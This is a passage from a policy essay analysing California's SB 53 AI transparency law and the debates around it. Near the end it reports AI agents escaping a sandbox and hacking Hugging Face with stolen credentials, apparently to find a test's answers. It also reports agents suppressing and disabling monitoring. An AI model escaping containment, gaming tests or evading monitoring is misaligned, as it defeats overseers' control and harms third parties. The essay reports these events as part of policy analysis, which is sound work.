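The gap may not last, because the threshold stays at 10^26 operations while distributed training runs keep growing. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from Covenant-72B, a distributed run would pass the threshold around the end of 2027. But Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier, and at that rate a run wouldn't pass the threshold until about 2029.

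Whether distributed training can reach the threshold depends largely on how many people will lend their machines. Epoch AI calculated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have managed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is below the threshold. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10^27. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency blog, describes plans to train a much larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. If that model used all trillion parameters for every token, its training would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

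Distributed training also wastes some computing power. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a developer training across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations to get the same performance. Such a developer would therefore reach the legal threshold with a weaker model than a company using one data center.

A collective that did use more than 10^26 operations would probably still escape most of SB 53. Whoever started the run would be a frontier developer, but a group of volunteers is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties. The legislature's decision to require less of developers without much revenue would help such a group far more than its training method would.

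### The largest developers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of distributed training that *Import AI* sometimes treats as one trend: large companies linking their own data centers, and communities pooling computers over the internet. One good reason for large companies to link data centers, mentioned in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, is that it is hard to find five gigawatts of electricity in one place.

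Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google has already trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. A model that size would need about 1,400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so this one was surely far below it. One of Google's main aims was to keep training going when chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that in simulations with 1.2 million chips, splitting the job among eight groups raised the share of useful computing time from 58% to 88%.

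If Google trained a frontier model this way, SB 53 would apply as it does now. Google would still be one developer with far more than $500 million in revenue, and the computing operations in all four regions would count toward the model's total. Epoch AI doesn't expect frontier companies to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about one-thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

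Clark's objection about distributed training therefore hardly applies to the largest developers today. It applies to know-your-customer rules, which SB 53 doesn't have, and to attempts to find secret training runs by watching data centers. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for SB 53. If a large company could build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it wouldn't have to publish the report the law requires for each new frontier model.

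The legislature would then have to lower the threshold. In issue 456, from 2026, Clark endorses a set of proposals that includes adaptable legal definitions, but also warns that a determined government can make a power much more forceful than its drafters intended. Changing the threshold by law is slower than letting an agency do it, as SB 1047 would have done, but it gives officials less room to expand their own authority.

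## SB 53 and Clark's argument for transparency

SB 53 requires developers that cross its thresholds to tell the public and the state much about their safety work, but it sets almost no standard for how good that work must be. Anthropic and Clark both supported this approach in 2025.

### What developers must disclose

The main document is the safety framework. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue) to publish and follow one. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change,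 with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. A small developer's report needs only basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

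A model that only the company's own staff use doesn't need a report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules.

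Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
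- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

This list is narrow enough that if spies copied a dangerous model's weights, the theft wouldn't count if nobody had yet been hurt. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary of them is due in January 2027.

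The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

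Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection and excluded contractors entirely. "Illusion" is a little strong, because older California law still protects employees who don't qualify under the new rules if they report a breach of SB 53. But the new rules don't protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

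Only the Attorney General can seek fines, and only from large developers. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. It has a defense against the false statement charge if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

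Most of these grounds for a fine appeared in Anthropic's July 2024 letter as the few cases in which it thought the state should act before a disaster. SB 53 therefore contains much of what Anthropic had proposed on honesty and disclosure, but not the other half of its proposal, special liability for catastrophes.

### What the law leaves to the developer

A company must explain in its framework how it sets its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't set their levels. The company in the earlier example has tests for help with biological weapons that are too thin for any careful developer to rely on. If it publishes its framework, follows it and describes it honestly, it hasn't broken SB 53. The state can't fine it under the act or use the act to make it run better tests. The main difference from having no law is that outsiders can read the framework and complain.

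The company also chooses how much to use outside evaluators, but it must disclose their role. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of the bill that required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

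*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. (Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic.) The law relies much more on trust than on checking, because it gives no agency a specific power to test a model or audit a framework. The state therefore depends heavily on documents from the companies and reports from their staff.

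### Why Anthropic endorsed it

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had plagued SB 1047. Its main argument was that, as models became more powerful, labs might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. If disclosure was mandatory, no company could gain an advantage by dropping it.

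Clark made the case for acting without Congress in his post on X the same day, writing that Anthropic had long preferred a federal standard but that, without one, the bill was "a solid blueprint for AI governance". When Newsom signed it, Clark said in a press statement that the law set meaningful transparency requirements without prescriptive mandates, and that federal standards remained essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Both remarks closely follow the company's position and express none of the doubts he raises in the newsletter.

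Anthropic also called SB 53's compute threshold an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. This last request was a marked shift from 2024, when it had wanted officials to be able to narrow SB 1047's coverage but not expand it.

### Clark's two essays of 2025

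Clark's 2024 essay was mostly about governments gaining too much power, but by spring 2025 he was writing about how hard it is for them to do anything. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, possible inflation and a stack of classified threats. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells the policymaker that something like a god is coming in two years and everyone may die.

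The policymaker can restrict exports, build up government expertise, negotiate voluntary promises from companies or change the law, and Clark describes the drawbacks of each. Export controls anger a large industry. New institutions take staff and money from other causes. In negotiations, the companies have more people and much better information. Legislation uses up political favors, and critics will call it both too weak and too strong. Even if all of this works, the policymaker's reward is having averted a disaster that most people never knew about. When the policymaker returns to the young expert, the expert says these were the minimum steps needed to buy time.

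The essay helps explain why Clark might want mandatory disclosure, though it doesn't propose it or name any bill. If companies know far more than the officials who deal with them, making the companies publish what they know narrows the gap and costs the government less than most of the alternatives.

Clark makes that argument in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", the October speech in issue 431. He says developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and don't fully understand the results. His example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Tests of the model showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. He adds that AI systems were starting to write substantial parts of the software used to train their successors. He doesn't claim the models are conscious, and says his policy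 ideas don't depend on whether they are.

Clark's political argument starts from his expectation that "there will surely be some crisis". Debate about AI was moving from specialists to the general public, and a public crisis would make it easier for policymakers to justify much more drastic measures. Clark wants a transparency system in place before then, designed around what people are worried about. He tells his audience to force companies like his to share economic data if they fear for jobs. He also tells them to make the companies monitor for harm to mental health and children, share that data, and publish details about misaligned systems, meaning ones whose goals differ from what people want.

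SB 53, then two weeks old, covered only part of the last of these demands. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which should include the risk of a model escaping control. But the law doesn't require them to publish evidence of misalignment that falls short of a catastrophic risk, and it keeps the summaries about internal models secret. It has no rules on sharing data about employment or mental health.

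The speech and the law also have different priorities. Clark wanted people in AI policy to spend less time promoting their own theories of disaster, such as cyberweapons and bioweapons, and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. SB 53 deals almost entirely with the kinds of disaster that people in AI policy were already warning about. Clark and the legislature agreed more about using disclosure than about what companies should disclose.

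His argument also has a gap, because data gathered before a crisis will improve the response only if it covers the right subject and officials have time to use it. A year earlier, Clark had argued that people are bad at predicting how AI will cause harm in practice. That is a good reason to collect information broadly, as he suggests, but it also means that a narrow disclosure law may not cover the subject of the next crisis.

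### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to the essay on X the day after it appeared. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. In a statement a week later, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and that startups were among its most important customers.

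Amodei answers the claim about startups well, at least for this law. A small company that trains a frontier model has only the lighter duties and can't be fined, and most startups don't train frontier models.

It is less convincing on motive. A law can help one large company against another, and Anthropic was asking California to require things that Anthropic already did. Clark had written in issue 410 that companies usually fight new laws, and at best help with them while trying to tilt the rules in their own favor. But the advantage to Anthropic was probably small because, by its account, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices.

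Clark's fear also seems sincere, or at least long-standing. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, he and Amodei were writing about AI systems pursuing the wrong goal. But a sincere fear can be exaggerated, and Clark had admitted that his warnings about GPT-2 were. The incidents of 2026 make his warnings about AI systems behaving unpredictably seem much more credible than they did when Sacks attacked them.

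The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against more demanding rules, which cost developers far more than publishing a framework does. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor new models during training and to require tighter cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company saying its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A chief executive he interviewed thought smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs.

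### Existing practice as law

The opposite complaint is that SB 53 hardly changes anything. Anthropic gave good evidence for this when it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. In its findings, the legislature similarly called safety frameworks an industry best practice.

The legislature answered that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and Anthropic answered that competition might lead developers to abandon voluntary practices. Both answers are reasonable, but the law only partly solves the problem Anthropic described. A developer must now publish a framework and follow it, but can still weaken it if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

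The complaint is also too broad. It applies to the frameworks and the model reports, but a company can now be fined for breaking its public safety promises or lying about them, and the duties to send the state internal risk summaries and incident reports are new.

Enforcing a company's own promises can be difficult, though, especially when they are vaguely written. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

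### The Hugging Face attack

The most important test of the law came in July 2026, when unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

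OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the OpenAI incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

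Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The category for models that deceive their developers comes closest to applying, but it requires both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could dispute either.

Wiener said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, and he was probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model's autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a judge for an order, which SB 53 doesn't do.

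Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua and Boone mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta is seeking fines of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants court orders and any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published.

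The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, the state learned far more about misaligned systems through an ordinary investigation than the public had under the transparency law. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This looks closer to the kind of deception SB 53 covers. If OpenAI reported it to the state, the report is confidential.

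The attack was a smaller version of the crisis Clark had predicted, and it made stronger policy easier to propose. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to cover models still in training. But the transparency system Clark had wanted in place before a crisis was too narrow to provide much of the information.

### Washington and the other states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to replace many of them.

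New York and Illinois have nonetheless enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers. In November 2026, Ziosi treated SB 53 as a working law, with officials still deciding how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi also said California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Federal policy has also moved toward some oversight. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026), Duball reported that companies were starting to adopt a safety framework from Trump, although it relied on them to regulate themselves.

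### Amodei's call for more

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks disclosure is enough. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups transparency laws with export controls and the collection of labor data as steps that "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. In his view, transparency would supply the evidence for better laws later. He thinks the time for those laws has come, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

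This account simplifies the record. In August 2024, Amodei told Newsom that transparency was essential but insufficient, and he also asked for stronger liability. A year later, Anthropic accepted a law without stronger liability.

Amodei now wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or, as in the "regulatory markets" idea from the paper Clark co-wrote, private organizations that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei wants protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and would limit the blocking power to those four risks. Even so, his proposal would let officials stop a model before it had hurt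 anyone, based on their judgment about which precautions were good enough. In 2024 Anthropic argued that officials didn't yet know enough to make that judgment.
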